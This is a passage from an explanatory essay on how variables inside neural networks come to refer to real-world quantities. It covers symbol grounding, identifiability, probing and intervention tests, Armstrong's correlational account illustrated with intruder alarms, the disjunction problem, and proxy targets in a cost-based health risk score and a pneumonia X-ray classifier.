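# How the variables inside learned models come to refer to real-world quantities

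## What it means for a model's variable to refer to something

People take the number on a thermometer to be about the temperature of the air around it. A neural network, a program that learns from examples to turn inputs into outputs, also produces numbers on the way to its answer. One of its hidden units (a small calculation between input and output) may give a value that rises on warm days and falls on cold ones, and an engineer who notices this may start to call it the temperature unit. Philosophers call the relation between a sign and what it stands for *reference*; AI researchers more often call it *grounding*. The problem with learned models is to explain when a number inside the model really refers to something in the world, and how anyone could find out.

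Mercury expands as it warms, so the height of the column in a thermometer rises and falls with the temperature. That alone makes the height about temperature in a modest sense. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) lists thermometers and smoke as stock examples of things that carry information about something else, and traces to the philosopher Fred Dretske the view that a system can represent only what it carries information about. But the height of the column also carries information about the volume of the mercury, and about whether someone has lit the stove. It stands for temperature in particular because of the scale on the glass, which a manufacturer put there and a buyer knows how to read.

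Training shapes a hidden unit to reduce prediction error, and nobody specifies in advance what the unit's values measure. Someone names the unit later, after observing how it behaves.

### From written symbols to learned variables

In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad posed an older version of this problem, which he called the symbol grounding problem. He asked how the symbols inside an AI system can mean something in themselves, and not only to the people who interpret them. He gave the example of a system that knows no language and is given a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. The system can look up a string of characters, then look up the characters in its definition, and so on, but it never gets from the characters to the things they name.

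Harnad was building on the Chinese room, a thought experiment that the philosopher John Searle published in 1980. In it, a man who knows no Chinese answers Chinese messages by following a rule book for shuffling the characters. Searle concluded that the man understands nothing, however fluent his answers, so running a program is not enough for understanding. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, separate the two arguments. Searle's argument is about understanding, which he leaves unexplained, and it applies to every kind of AI. Harnad asks only how a symbol gets its meaning, whether or not the system understands anything, and he thought the problem could be solved.

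His target was software like SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd wrote at MIT in 1968. SHRDLU took typed English commands and moved virtual blocks, cones and balls. Its code fixed what "red" and "block" corresponded to in that small virtual world, and an explicit axiom ruled out two blocks in the same place. One can object that the meaning in such a program is borrowed, and Quigley and Maynard (2026) remark in *On Measuring Grounding and Generalizing Grounding Problems* that such hand-coded symbols were meaningful mainly to programmers. Still, Winograd had written down what "block" stood for, so nobody had to discover it.

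A network that learns has no such line of code. A language model turns each piece of text into a vector, a long list of numbers, and training adjusts those numbers until the model predicts the next piece well. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that the resulting vectors are not arbitrary labels, because statistical patterns in the data shape them, but they argue that Harnad's question still applies. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) asks how vector states can be about entities, properties or events. SHRDLU's programmer stipulated what its variables meant, and one could argue over whether stipulation is good enough. Any meaning we assign to a learned variable is instead a hypothesis, which may be false and usually competes with other hypotheses.

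"Grounding" itself has several uses, and Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five. The one that matters here is what they call referential grounding: whatever connects a representation to the thing in the world that it represents. Harnad's own remedy was to tie symbols to sensory representations, and their objection to it is a good one. It connects one inner item to another, and leaves open how the sensory item came to be about anything. (Whether a model trained on text alone can have referents is a dispute of its own, and a lively one.)

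### The terms, in one example

Suppose an energy company trains a network to forecast a town's demand for heating. The inputs come from a daily log that records the date, cloud cover, humidity and wind, but not the temperature.

- An *internal variable* is a quantity that a model computes on the way from input to output, such as the value of one hidden unit in the forecaster.
- Its *referent* is the thing or quantity in the world that it is about: the outdoor temperature, perhaps.
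- The *intended quantity* is the referent that the people who build or use the model want the variable to have. The company wants temperature, because people heat their homes when they are cold.
- A *proxy* goes together with the intended quantity in the training data but can come apart from it elsewhere. Cold days are mostly short days, so hours of daylight can stand in for temperature through most of the year.
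- A *probe* is a simple model that someone trains to read a chosen quantity off another model's activations, that is, off the current values of its units. With a year of separate thermometer records, the company could train one to recover the temperature from the forecaster's hidden units.
- An *intervention* means changing an internal variable by hand to see whether the output changes as it should: overwrite a 10 with a 15 and check that the forecast falls.
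- A *distribution shift* is a difference between the situations in training and those in use, such as a January as mild as April after a run of ordinary winters.

### Why the same predictions allow different variables

Good forecasts do not settle what the hidden unit is about, and a line of algebra shows why. Split the network into two stages. The first, $f$, turns the day's log $x$ into the internal variable, and the second, $h$, turns the variable into a forecast, so the whole network computes $h(f(x))$. Now take any invertible function $g$, meaning any function that another function can undo. Let the first stage produce $g(f(x))$ instead, and let the second stage undo $g$ before it does its old work. Then

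$$(h \circ g^{-1})\big(g(f(x))\big) = h(f(x))$$

for every $x$ whatsoever. No test of the forecasts can tell the two networks apart, however large the test.

For example, suppose the original variable is the temperature $c$ in whole degrees Celsius, and the second stage computes demand as $100 - 3c$ megawatts. At 10 degrees, the forecast is 70 megawatts. A second network stores the temperature in Fahrenheit, so its variable is 50, but its second stage converts back to Celsius before applying the formula and also forecasts 70. A third network writes the Celsius temperature with two digits and reverses them, so 5 degrees is stored as 50, 10 as 01, and 15 as 51. The stored numbers no longer rise with the temperature, but the second stage reverses the digits again before applying the formula, so the forecast at 10 degrees is still 70.

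The fourth variable in the table is of another kind. It holds hours of daylight.

| Day | Celsius | Fahrenheit | Digits reversed | Hours of daylight | Actual demand | Forecast from daylight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter, in training | 5 | 41 | 50 | 8 | 85 | 85 |
| Spring, in training | 10 | 50 | 01 | 12 | 70 | 70 |
| Summer, in training | 15 | 59 | 51 | 16 | 55 | 55 |
| Mild winter day, in use | 10 | 50 | 01 | 8 | 70 | 85 |

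On the three training days, daylight equals $4 + 0.8c$, so those rows alone can't distinguish it from a change of unit, such as Fahrenheit, which equals $32 + 1.8c$. Switching to Fahrenheit is harmless because it measures the same quantity as $c$, and the formula holds on every possible day. Daylight is a different quantity, and its formula holds only on the days in the log. It fails on the mild winter day, and the forecast misses by 15 megawatts.

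The reversed digits fall somewhere between the two. They are still about temperature and lose no information, but a linear probe would decode them poorly. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (2026) makes similar distinctions among learned variables. In its mildest class, the model recovers the true quantities up to order and scale. For example, its three variables might be twice the third quantity, the negative of the first, and half the second. In the next class, an invertible function warps each quantity separately, so linear correlation with the true values can be misleading. Mixing the quantities together is worse. If one unit stores temperature plus wind speed and another stores temperature minus wind speed, the pair loses no information, but neither unit alone is about temperature.

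A network can also hold a variable that its second stage ignores. In *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning*, Sevetlidis (2026) constructs such a network by appending any extra quantity $q(x)$ to the internal variables. Every prediction stays the same, but a probe can now read $q$ off the network. He proves more generally that predictions guarantee a property of the internal variables exactly when every admissible pair of stages with those predictions has the property. A forecaster's predictions therefore can't guarantee that its internal variables contain no information about the weekday, since one can append the weekday and ignore it. A test score guarantees even less, because many different predictors can earn the same score. Sevetlidis also compared image classifiers on Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures in which the background usually indicates the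 type of bird, and found that different training constraints led to different internal variables at similar accuracy.

The algebra assumes that the second stage can be any function, but real networks are more limited. A model's internal variables are identifiable if the data and stated assumptions determine them up to harmless changes, so identifiability depends on which assumptions are made. For a standard autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and reconstructs it, *Properties from Mechanisms* (2021) finds the first stage essentially unconstrained. For one common family of classifiers, *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) states a theorem that, if the model meets a diversity condition, equal predictions fix the variables up to a linear map, which can still mix them. Ten forecasters could all learn a variable that tracks daylight, so agreement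 between training runs doesn't establish a match with the ground truth either. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) treats the two separately.

### Three questions to put to a variable

If predictions are not enough to establish that a unit is about temperature, the claim needs another basis. Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, draws three criteria from the philosophy of cognitive science. A pattern of activations represents a property if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information for its task, and the pattern could in principle misrepresent the property. These criteria can be asked as three questions, with a small change to the last.

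*Does the variable carry information about the quantity?* The usual measure is mutual information, which Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, writes as

$$I(X,Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y),$$

where $H(X)$ is the average surprise in learning the value of $X$, and $H(X \mid Y)$ is the surprise that remains for someone who already knows $Y$. If the three training days are equally common, the temperature has an entropy of $\log_2 3$, or about 1.58 bits. Knowing the hidden variable removes all of it, so the variable carries 1.58 bits about temperature, and this holds for Celsius, Fahrenheit, reversed digits and daylight alike. In practice Harding would train a probe and check it on days that it had not seen. A yes is necessary but cheap. Yetman's map of Toronto carries information about the ink at the factory that printed it, and nobody would call it a map of the ink. *Probing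 Classifiers* (2021) makes the matching point about networks, that what follows from a successful probe is less obvious than people tend to assume.

*Does the model use the variable as that quantity?* A person can use a map to navigate or to mop up spilled milk, but only navigating depends on the streets it shows. For a network, the test is to intervene by overwriting the unit and seeing whether the forecast changes. This guards against a worry that Goldstein and Levinstein describe, that a powerful probe might compute the quantity itself. If the forecaster's activations preserve the date, a probe could learn the usual temperature for each date and report it, even though the forecaster never computed a temperature.

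The daylight network shows one of the test's limits. Raising its variable by hand from 8 to 12 lowers the forecast from 85 to 70, exactly as it should if the variable were temperature going from 5 to 10. The intervention proves that the network uses the variable, but not that it uses the variable as temperature rather than daylight.

Passing an intervention test also does not single out one account of what a network computes. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. XOR can be computed through different intermediate steps, which give the hidden units different meanings. They tried only two candidate algorithms and found that each passed the intervention test perfectly in several places in the same network. *The Non-Linear Representation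 Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under mild conditions, any algorithm fits any network perfectly if the map between them can be arbitrarily nonlinear. In its experiments, even networks with random weights, which had learned nothing, got nearly perfect scores. If any decoding is allowed, one can find temperature in almost any network, so an intervention result means little without a limit on the decoding. The usual limit is to allow only linear maps, which is sensible only where there is reason to think that the network stores the quantity linearly.

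*Does the variable still track the quantity when the proxy no longer does?* On the mild winter day, the Celsius, Fahrenheit and reversed-digit variables all change with the air temperature, while the daylight variable stays at 8. This is the only one of the three questions that separates daylight from temperature in the table. It also helps clarify what Harding means by error. The 8 is correct about daylight and wrong only if the variable was supposed to represent temperature, so we have to settle what the variable refers to before we can call the 8 an error. Harding allows that a representation can go wrong because the first stage malfunctions, or because the inputs have shifted while everything inside the model works as before. Philosophers disagree about the second case. On some theories, a variable that works as usual on shifted inputs has not misrepresented anything.

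How far a variable must follow its quantity is a matter of degree, and Quigley and Maynard define grounding that way. They ask the evaluator to declare the context, the disturbances the system should withstand and the population of situations that counts. Accuracy on a fixed test set is a single measurement under one such declaration. If the energy company declares only ordinary winters in this town, its daylight unit passes. If it plans to sell the forecaster to a town near the equator, where the days hardly change length, it should test the unit there first.

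## An intruder alarm: reference as correlation across situations

If the company tests its forecaster only on ordinary winters, a unit that tracks daylight looks like one that tracks temperature. Whether a variable is grounded therefore seems to depend on which situations one counts. The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong based his account of grounding on this dependence, starting from an old debate about thermostats.

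The thermostat in question switches the heating off when the room is a degree above the set temperature, and on when it is a degree below. The computer scientist John McCarthy (1979), in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, ascribed three possible beliefs to it: that the room is too cold, that it is too hot, and that it is OK. He also gave it one goal, that the room should be OK, and nothing else. It has no opinion about the weather or about who won the battle of Waterloo. McCarthy granted that nobody needs beliefs to understand a thermostat, and he admitted that the claim was partly a provocation. But he found such talk useful for repairs. When the upstairs of his own house got too hot, he could ask whether the upstairs thermostat wrongly believed that it was cold there, or whether the furnace thermostat was wrong about the water. (Neither was. A valve had stuck.)

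Searle, who devised the Chinese room argument, rejected the idea that thermostats have beliefs. In *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980), he asked readers to think hard for one minute about what it would take for a piece of metal on the wall to have real beliefs, the kind that can be strong or weak, nervous or secure. He thought people talk about thermostats this way because they extend their own purposes to their tools. And if thermostats did have beliefs, he argued, AI research could never explain how a mind differs from a thermostat or a liver. McCarthy replied in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980) that he meant only machines whose state people can best describe by ascribing beliefs, not every machine. A child can understand, for example, that a candle held under a thermostat will fool it into thinking the room is too hot.

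Armstrong thought this debate should instead have asked how well a particular internal variable matches a particular thing, which can be measured. For example, McCarthy's candle, sunlight on the sensor, and a swapped input wire each make the thermostat's reading differ from the room's temperature. The reading still matches the current in the wire in all these cases, so "it measures current" describes the thermostat better than "it measures temperature" does. A person in charge of the thermometer would move it into the shade to keep its reading close to the room's temperature.

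His definition has three parts: an external variable $x$, an internal variable $X$, and a set $E$ of environments. Each environment is a whole situation, including the weather, the wiring and anyone trying to interfere. $X$ is a symbol for $x$ across $E$ to the extent that you can infer $x$ from $X$ in those environments. One can measure this by the mutual information $I(X,x)$.

### Five ways to detect an intruder

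People are better at noticing other people than at judging temperature, so Armstrong replaced temperature with human presence in his example. His external variable $x$ is 1 if any human is inside a certain greenhouse, which starts empty, and 0 otherwise. Five agents each have an internal variable that usually matches $x$.

The first alarm is on the door and goes off when the door opens and breaks a circuit. A burglar can avoid setting it off by climbing through a window, and wind or an earthquake can set it off when nobody is there. Its variable matches "the circuit is broken" much better than "there is a human inside", and Armstrong concludes that if the variable means anything, it means something close to the former.

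Armstrong's next example is a heat-detecting camera that responds to anything roughly human in size and temperature. It detects the burglar at the window, but infrared-opaque paint on the lens blinds it, and a bear can trigger it.

The third agent is a motivated human guard who looks in from time to time. A clever adversary might manage to make the guard see a person who isn't there or miss one who is, but both are hard, and the second is probably harder. The fourth is a person with plenty of time and money who does nothing except detect intruders, and who can add alarms, cameras and crowds of onlookers. The fifth is a superintelligent robot version of the fourth.

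Each agent agrees with $x$ in a much larger set of environments than the agents before it, but the larger set does not contain all of the smaller ones. A burglar who paints over the lens and then walks in by the door evades the camera but trips the alarm. Someone disguised as a table may fool the guard but still show up on the camera. Some manipulation might exploit the resourceful human's personality but fail on the guard. Armstrong uses the no-free-lunch theorems (roughly, that no computable method does best in every possible environment) to infer that in some extremely complicated environments the robot is wrong and the other four are right. No variable can therefore correlate perfectly with $x$ in every environment, so no symbol is perfectly grounded.

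A small calculation makes "a matter of degree" less vague. The table lists seven situations, with 1 for "human" and 0 for "no human".

| Situation | Truth | Door alarm | Camera | Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody comes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A passer-by walks in at the door | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A burglar climbs in at the window | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Wind blows the door open | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A bear climbs in at the window | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
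| A burglar paints the lens and uses the door | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A burglar dressed as a table uses the window | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

If only the first two situations occur, and equally often, all three variables carry one bit about the intruder, the most they could carry, and nothing distinguishes them. If we add the window and the wind, again with equal weights, the door alarm carries zero bits about the intruder but still carries one bit about the circuit. The camera and the guard still carry one bit about the intruder. Adding the bear and the paint lowers the camera to 0.08 bits and leaves the guard at one. Adding the burglar in the table costume lowers the guard to about half a bit.

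Only the list of situations changes from one calculation to the next, while the camera's internals stay the same. On this account, we can't say whether the camera detects humans without specifying where it is used.

### An encyclopaedia that nobody can read

In 2020 Armstrong made the idea more formal with a thought experiment about translation. It involves a detailed encyclopaedia of the world written in Linear A, an undeciphered script from Minoan Crete. The encyclopaedia is useless on its own. If a short Rosetta Stone, with the same few texts in Linear A and English, were enough to learn the language, the encyclopaedia would become very valuable, even though the stone itself contains hardly any information about the world.

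To explain where the value came from, Armstrong starts with a set of *features* of the world, $F_W$, such as whether a rabbit is present or whether fur is. A probability distribution $Q_W$ over these features records which ones tend to go together. The Minoan author, agent $A$, has her own set of features, $F_A$, which she writes in Linear A. A grounding map

$$g_A: F_W \to F_A$$

takes each feature of the world to her symbol for it. She writes down much of what she knows about $Q_W$ in these symbols. An English reader, agent $B$, has a different map, $g_B: F_W \to F_B$, into English. If $B$ knew $g_A$, he could run it backwards from a Minoan symbol to the feature in the world, then apply his own map to reach the English word. The combined map is $g_B \circ g_A^{-1}$, and the bilingual key supplies it directly, without anyone having to point at a rabbit.

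A random process could produce a second book with the same length and entropy. In principle, someone could write a key that "translated" its random strings into truths about the world, but the key would have to be enormous because it would need to contain all those truths itself. Armstrong calls the Minoan encyclopaedia potentially grounded because a *short* key exists, and a short key exists only because a grounded author wrote the book. The length of the key is also a useful test for learned models, since the unlimited decoder from Section 1, which can find almost anything in almost any network, is a very long key.

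Armstrong argues that even without a key, the statistics of the symbols are evidence about their meaning. His example borrows "gavagai", a word the philosopher W. V. Quine made up for a similar puzzle. Suppose we suspect that "gavagai" means either *rabbit* or *cooked meal*, and that another symbol, "snark", means *fur*. Let $p = Q_A(\text{snark} \mid \text{gavagai})$, the probability that $A$ gives to snark when gavagai is present. If $p$ is near 1, "gavagai" probably means *rabbit*, since rabbits have fur, and if $p$ is near 0, "gavagai" probably means *cooked meal*.

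This depends on the guess about "snark". If "snark" means *steam*, a $p$ near 1 favours the meal. So the number constrains pairs of interpretations, and ruling out the wrong pairs takes more symbols. Armstrong acknowledges that none of these readings is definite. He also points out that some differences in meaning don't affect behaviour at first. An agent that has met only white rabbits might use "gavagai" for *white rabbit*, or might use it for *rabbit* and believe that all rabbits are white. It will behave the same in both cases until it meets a brown rabbit.

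Armstrong then revises the definition so that it no longer refers to the world. He says nobody can define "human being" cleanly in terms of physics, so one shouldn't assume that the world comes already divided into features. In the revised version, each grounding map starts from an agent's private history of inputs and outputs. $B$ estimates one of $A$'s features and regards it as perfectly grounded if some feature of his own gets the same probabilities for every history $B$ could have. This is far too strict for practice. If the feature is the number of people in a room, $B$ should trust $A$'s count when $A$ is in the room and $B$ is not, but usually not when $B$ is in the room and $A$ is not. He should also discount $A$'s count when the lighting is poor and a convincing humanoid robot is present.

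This move has a drawback. Suppose that $A$ feels fear and disgust together whenever she gets cold, and at no other time. $B$ could treat the combination as a single feature, "cold", and use it to predict the temperature quite successfully, although $A$ has no such feature. Armstrong accepts that $B$ could be wrong about everything inside $A$ and still find her symbols well grounded. That may be fine for someone who only wants to read the temperature, but anyone who wants to know what a network itself computes needs more.

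### Human, or human-or-bear?

Philosophers of mind had examined correlational accounts long before Armstrong, and found a problem that also applies to his definition. Suppose horses cause a certain mental state, and cows also cause it on dark nights. The state then correlates more reliably with *horse or cow* than with *horse*. If the best correlation fixes the meaning, the state means *horse or cow*, and a person who takes a cow for a horse has made no mistake. We would like to say instead that the state means *horse* and that the person is mistaken about the cow.

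This is the disjunction problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, Jerry Fodor gave it its best-known form in 1984. He was criticizing Fred Dretske's theory, which derived meaning from the information a state carries. Roche and Sober note in *Disjunction and Distality* that Dretske had already discussed the essence of the problem.

Across the first six situations in the table, the camera carries 0.08 bits about whether a human is inside, 0.46 bits about whether a human or a bear is inside, and a full bit about whether a warm, human-sized body is in front of a clean lens. By Armstrong's measure, the last description is the best match, which means the camera has never made an error. Armstrong seems to accept this result for the door alarm, which he says is really about the circuit. But the same argument applies to the guard, whose variable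 matches "something that looks human to the guard" better than it matches "human".

Fodor's argument fails for some measures of correlation. Roche and Sober construct a case in which a state raises the probability of $X$ from 0.18 to 0.39 and lowers the probability of $X$-or-$Y$ from 0.82 to 0.61, so $X$ alone is the better match. The detector in this case is odd, however, because it also fires nearly every time neither $X$ nor $Y$ is present. Roche and Sober call their own requirement very weak, so meeting it is only a minor success.

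Roche and Sober also raise a second problem, which is to explain why a state refers to a distant cause rather than a nearer one. A human warms the sensor, the warm sensor sends a current, and the current sets off the camera's alarm. Information can be lost along this chain but not gained, so the final state carries at least as much information about the current as about the human. Roche and Sober examined eight theories that determine meaning from probabilities alone, along with 240 combinations of them. Some could favour *horse* over *horse or cow*, and some could favour the animal over its image on the retina, but none could do both. Replacing the theories' measures with the standard correlation coefficient or with mutual information did not help. One peculiar measure, which squares the probabilities, could do both, but it failed when they added the reasonable requirement that both animals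 make the state more likely.

Armstrong's wide sets of environments offer some defence here. If someone paints over one camera, the resourceful human checks another or asks the onlookers, so no single sensor reading matches her belief as well as the intruder's presence does. But a long list of readings joined by "or" might still match her belief just as well, as Roche and Sober point out in a similar case.

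### Two attempts to make error possible

One reply restricts which causes count toward a state's meaning. A tree usually adds one ring a year, so we say that twelve rings mean twelve years, even though a terrible season may leave no ring. Similarly, the meaning of the horse state might depend only on what causes it under *normal conditions*, such as good light and a reasonable distance. Cows seen on dark nights then don't affect the meaning, so the state can be wrong when they cause it.

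Fodor had two objections, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates with dogs and foxes instead of horses and cows. First, if only horses in good light cause the state under normal conditions, it is unclear why the state means *horse* rather than *horse in good light*. Second, even if the state means *horse* in good light, it could still mean *horse or cow* in the dark. Specifying normal conditions also doesn't settle whether the state refers to the distant horse or to its image on the retina, because a horse in good light still causes that image.

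Dretske's version resembles the way models are trained. He restricted the relevant correlations to a learning period, during which a teacher makes sure that the learner sees horses under good conditions and gets the distinctions right. Mistakes become possible once the training is over. Fodor objected that a cow wandering past in the dark on the last day of training would have set off the state too, so the learner had learned *horse or cow* all along. Philosophers in this tradition can't reply that the teacher meant *horse*, because they want to explain meaning without relying on what somebody else means.

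An engineer can rely on the designer's intention to settle which quantity a variable should track. The designer of a greenhouse alarm can declare that it ought to detect humans, and count the bear as an error. But the variable may still track a proxy. Armstrong's own example is an image classifier trained on black cats and white dogs. He says that "cat" and "black" are synonyms within its training set, and that asking which one it has learned has no real meaning until someone shows it a white cat or a black dog.

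Fodor's own solution, *asymmetric dependence*, looks at how the causes depend on each other. Cows set off the horse state only because horses do: if horses stopped setting it off, a cow mistaken for a horse would stop as well. The reverse does not hold, since a person could learn to recognise cows in the dark and go on recognising horses. So the state means *horse*, and cows cause it by mistake. (Accounts that appeal to a selected function take another route.)

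This test gives different results for the guard and the camera, and both are sensible. A shop-window dummy alarms the guard only because people do. But the camera responds only to size and heat, so a bear would still set it off even if people did not, for example because every human wore an insulated suit. The camera's alarm therefore does not mean *human*, and its response to the bear is not a mistake about humans.

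But the theory has trouble with brains, and more with neural networks, because the horse state can be produced directly. Microelectrodes could do this in a brain, and anyone with access to a network's weights can do it by overwriting a unit. Neither method depends on horses. The theory also has trouble with things that look alike. People once lumped two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, together as jade. If either stopped causing the jade state, the other would too, so neither is the more basic cause. The deepest objection is that we still need to explain why cows can cause this pattern of neurons only because horses can. Saying that the pattern means *horse* would assume what the theory set out to explain.

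### Who chooses the environments?

If someone has to choose which conditions count as normal, someone also has to choose Armstrong's $E$. The table above suggests how much that choice matters. Over the first four situations, the camera scores one bit and the door alarm zero. Over the first six, they tie at 0.08 bits because the burglar who paints the lens happens to use the door, so leaving him out would favor the camera.

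Armstrong's answer is to take a prior that gives simpler environments more weight, update it on the assumption that the world is roughly as we believe it to be, and ask how probable each agent's set of good environments is. He would bet that the ranking, from least to most probable, is door alarm, camera, guard, resourceful human, robot. This is better than a hand-picked list, but someone still has to choose the computer language that defines "simple" and whose beliefs to use for the update. A burglar is a further problem, because he deliberately looks for an improbable situation in which the alarm fails and then brings it about.

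In his earlier temperature example, Armstrong sorted environments by how hostile they are: a laboratory, ordinary life, one with a dim saboteur, one with an intelligent saboteur, and finally all environments. The thermostat has trouble in ordinary life. A human with a thermometer does well until the intelligent saboteur arrives, and Armstrong says perhaps we should conclude that humans do not truly understand temperature there. But he still sees a difference, because a human who is told about the trick may be able to correct for it, while no information would make the thermostat behave correctly.

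He adds that the target must still make sense in the environment. If a situation is so strange that nobody could say whether the thing in the greenhouse counts as human, an alarm that stays silent has not failed.

So the correlational account works well for grading how closely a variable tracks a quantity, once someone has named the quantity and listed the situations to check. It does much less to explain why the variable is about that quantity. People doing safety work often need the grading, and it usefully forces them to write down the situations.

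### A forecast from 2020

Armstrong also used his account to predict that the GPT series would level off at or near the best current human ability. The GPT models of the time had learned from text, and he thought their symbols were almost certainly ungrounded. Such a model might learn a full physical model of humanity and enough of the universe to explain what people write, or it might learn a simplified model of how humans produce text. He thought the simplified model was far more plausible, and that as long as it predicted text well, nothing would push the system towards the full one.

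By 2026, AI systems built on language models had helped to solve open mathematical problems, including some of the hundreds left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The systems have kept improving, and the forecast that they would plateau near human ability looks wrong for mathematics. A determined defender of the forecast could still call their ability "near" human, because humans might have been able to solve these problems, and some of Erdős's had attracted little effort.

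It is harder to say which step of the argument failed. The symbols may have become grounded, or a system may be able to do more with ungrounded symbols than Armstrong expected. A change in training may also explain it. Armstrong had named reinforcement learning, in which a system earns rewards for good results, as one of the pressures that could force a richer model. OpenAI now uses it on its leading models. Rewards for correct proofs can push a system beyond imitating mathematicians, whether or not its symbols are grounded.

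Mathematics is also a poor test of the kind of grounding in the greenhouse example. A proof checker tests whether each line follows from the lines before it, and never compares a symbol with anything outside the proof. A system could excel at mathematics and still have a "human in the greenhouse" variable that fails as soon as someone paints the lens. Armstrong's own proposed test was more relevant. He suggested giving GPT-3 or a successor all the physics papers up to 1904 and seeing whether it arrives at special and general relativity.

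## A health-care risk score: predicting cost in place of illness

The makers and users of a commercial risk score for American patients did not agree on what it should measure. The manufacturer trained the score to predict how much a patient's care would cost, while hospitals used it to find the patients who most needed help. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, had the score's inputs, outputs and training target, along with the patients' medical records. Outsiders rarely get all of these for a commercial product, and having them let the researchers trace a fault to its source.

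Hospitals used the score to choose patients for care programmes that offer dedicated nurses and extra appointments to people with complex illnesses. Places are expensive, so hospitals want to give them to the patients who would benefit most. Benefit is hard to predict, and hospitals assumed that the patients with the greatest need for care would benefit most, so the score was meant to represent that need. By industry estimates, tools of this kind score roughly 200 million people in the United States each year.

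The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at one large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. For each patient, the algorithm used a year of insurance claims data, including age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medications and detailed costs, but not race. It was trained to predict the patient's total medical spending in the following year. A score above the 97th percentile automatically identified a patient for the programme, and a score above the 55th prompted the patient's doctor to consider enrolling the patient.

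### Equal scores, unequal illness

At the 97th percentile of the risk score, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients had more severe diabetes, hypertension, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

Their costs, however, were about the same. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost \$5,147 and White patients \$4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were \$35,541 and \$34,059. If $R$ is the score, $C$ the cost and $H$ the number of chronic conditions, then

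$$E[C \mid R, \text{Black}] \approx E[C \mid R, \text{White}], \quad\text{but}\quad E[H \mid R, \text{Black}] > E[H \mid R, \text{White}].$$

Both can be true because Black patients with the same number of chronic conditions cost \$1,801 less per year on average. All the patients had insurance, but poorer patients may still live far from a clinic, lack transport, or be unable to leave a job or a child. Obermeyer and colleagues also point to mistrust and to doctors' own prejudices. They cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a White doctor. Those with a Black doctor accepted more of the recommended preventive care. Their data show the gap in spending, but not how much each of these causes contributes to it.

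For example, suppose care costs \$2,000 per condition in one group and \$1,600 in another group that has more trouble reaching a doctor. Care for a patient in the first group with four conditions and care for a patient in the second group with five both cost \$8,000. A perfect predictor of cost has to give the two patients the same score, so making the predictor more accurate can't fix the problem.

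No test against spending, the score's own target, could have revealed the fault either. The predictions would have passed even if the manufacturer had checked them on new patients or for each race separately. The Society of Actuaries also measured accuracy by cost prediction when it evaluated ten widely used algorithms, including this one. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that even a conventional check of construct validity (whether a measure captures the concept it is supposed to capture) would have found cost acceptable. That seems too pessimistic, because comparing cost with illness in each racial group is a check of construct validity, and it revealed the fault. But someone first has to decide that the concept to be measured is illness, and then find data on it.

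In Section 1's terms, the score was a good thermometer with the wrong scale on the glass.

### Changing the target

To measure the effect of the bias, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated its removal. They compared White patients just above the cut-off with Black patients just below it, and swapped them whenever the Black patient had more chronic conditions, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those automatically identified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The swaps used recorded illnesses rather than predicted ones, so the 46.5% is better read as a measure of the bias than as a forecast of a new score's results.

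They also trained three new predictors in the same way, changing only the target. The table shows what share of the hospital's costs and chronic conditions the 3% of patients that each predictor ranked highest accounted for.

| Training target | Share of all costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
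| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each predictor did reasonably well on the other two targets, but the choice among them nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top group. Someone looking only at accuracy might have thought the choice unimportant.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own national data, covering 3.7 million patients, and found the same bias. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients. The manufacturer then worked with the researchers on a new target that combined health with cost, leaving the rest of the system unchanged. With the new target, the excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%.

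Doctors' judgement had done much less to correct the bias than selection by predicted health would have. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Random selection among patients with similar scores would have made that 18.3%, and choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have made it 26.9%.

A more recent audit, *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (2026), compared two simple models on the original study's features, one trained to predict cost and the other to predict the number of conditions. Predicting conditions again reduced the racial gap substantially. The audit also found a gap between the sexes, which a check for racial gaps alone would have missed. The cost model overestimated women's conditions by 0.73 more than men's, while the conditions model showed no such gap.

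### The right target and the wrong cue

A model can also have a sensible target and predict it from the wrong evidence. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks to find pneumonia in chest X-rays from American hospitals. According to the labels, 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York showed pneumonia, compared with only 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), so knowing where an image came from revealed a lot about its label.

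Zech and colleagues trained a network to recognise which hospital an image came from, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the images from these two sources. One clue was a metal token that technicians put in the corner of the picture to mark left or right, but most other parts of the image could also be used to identify the hospital.

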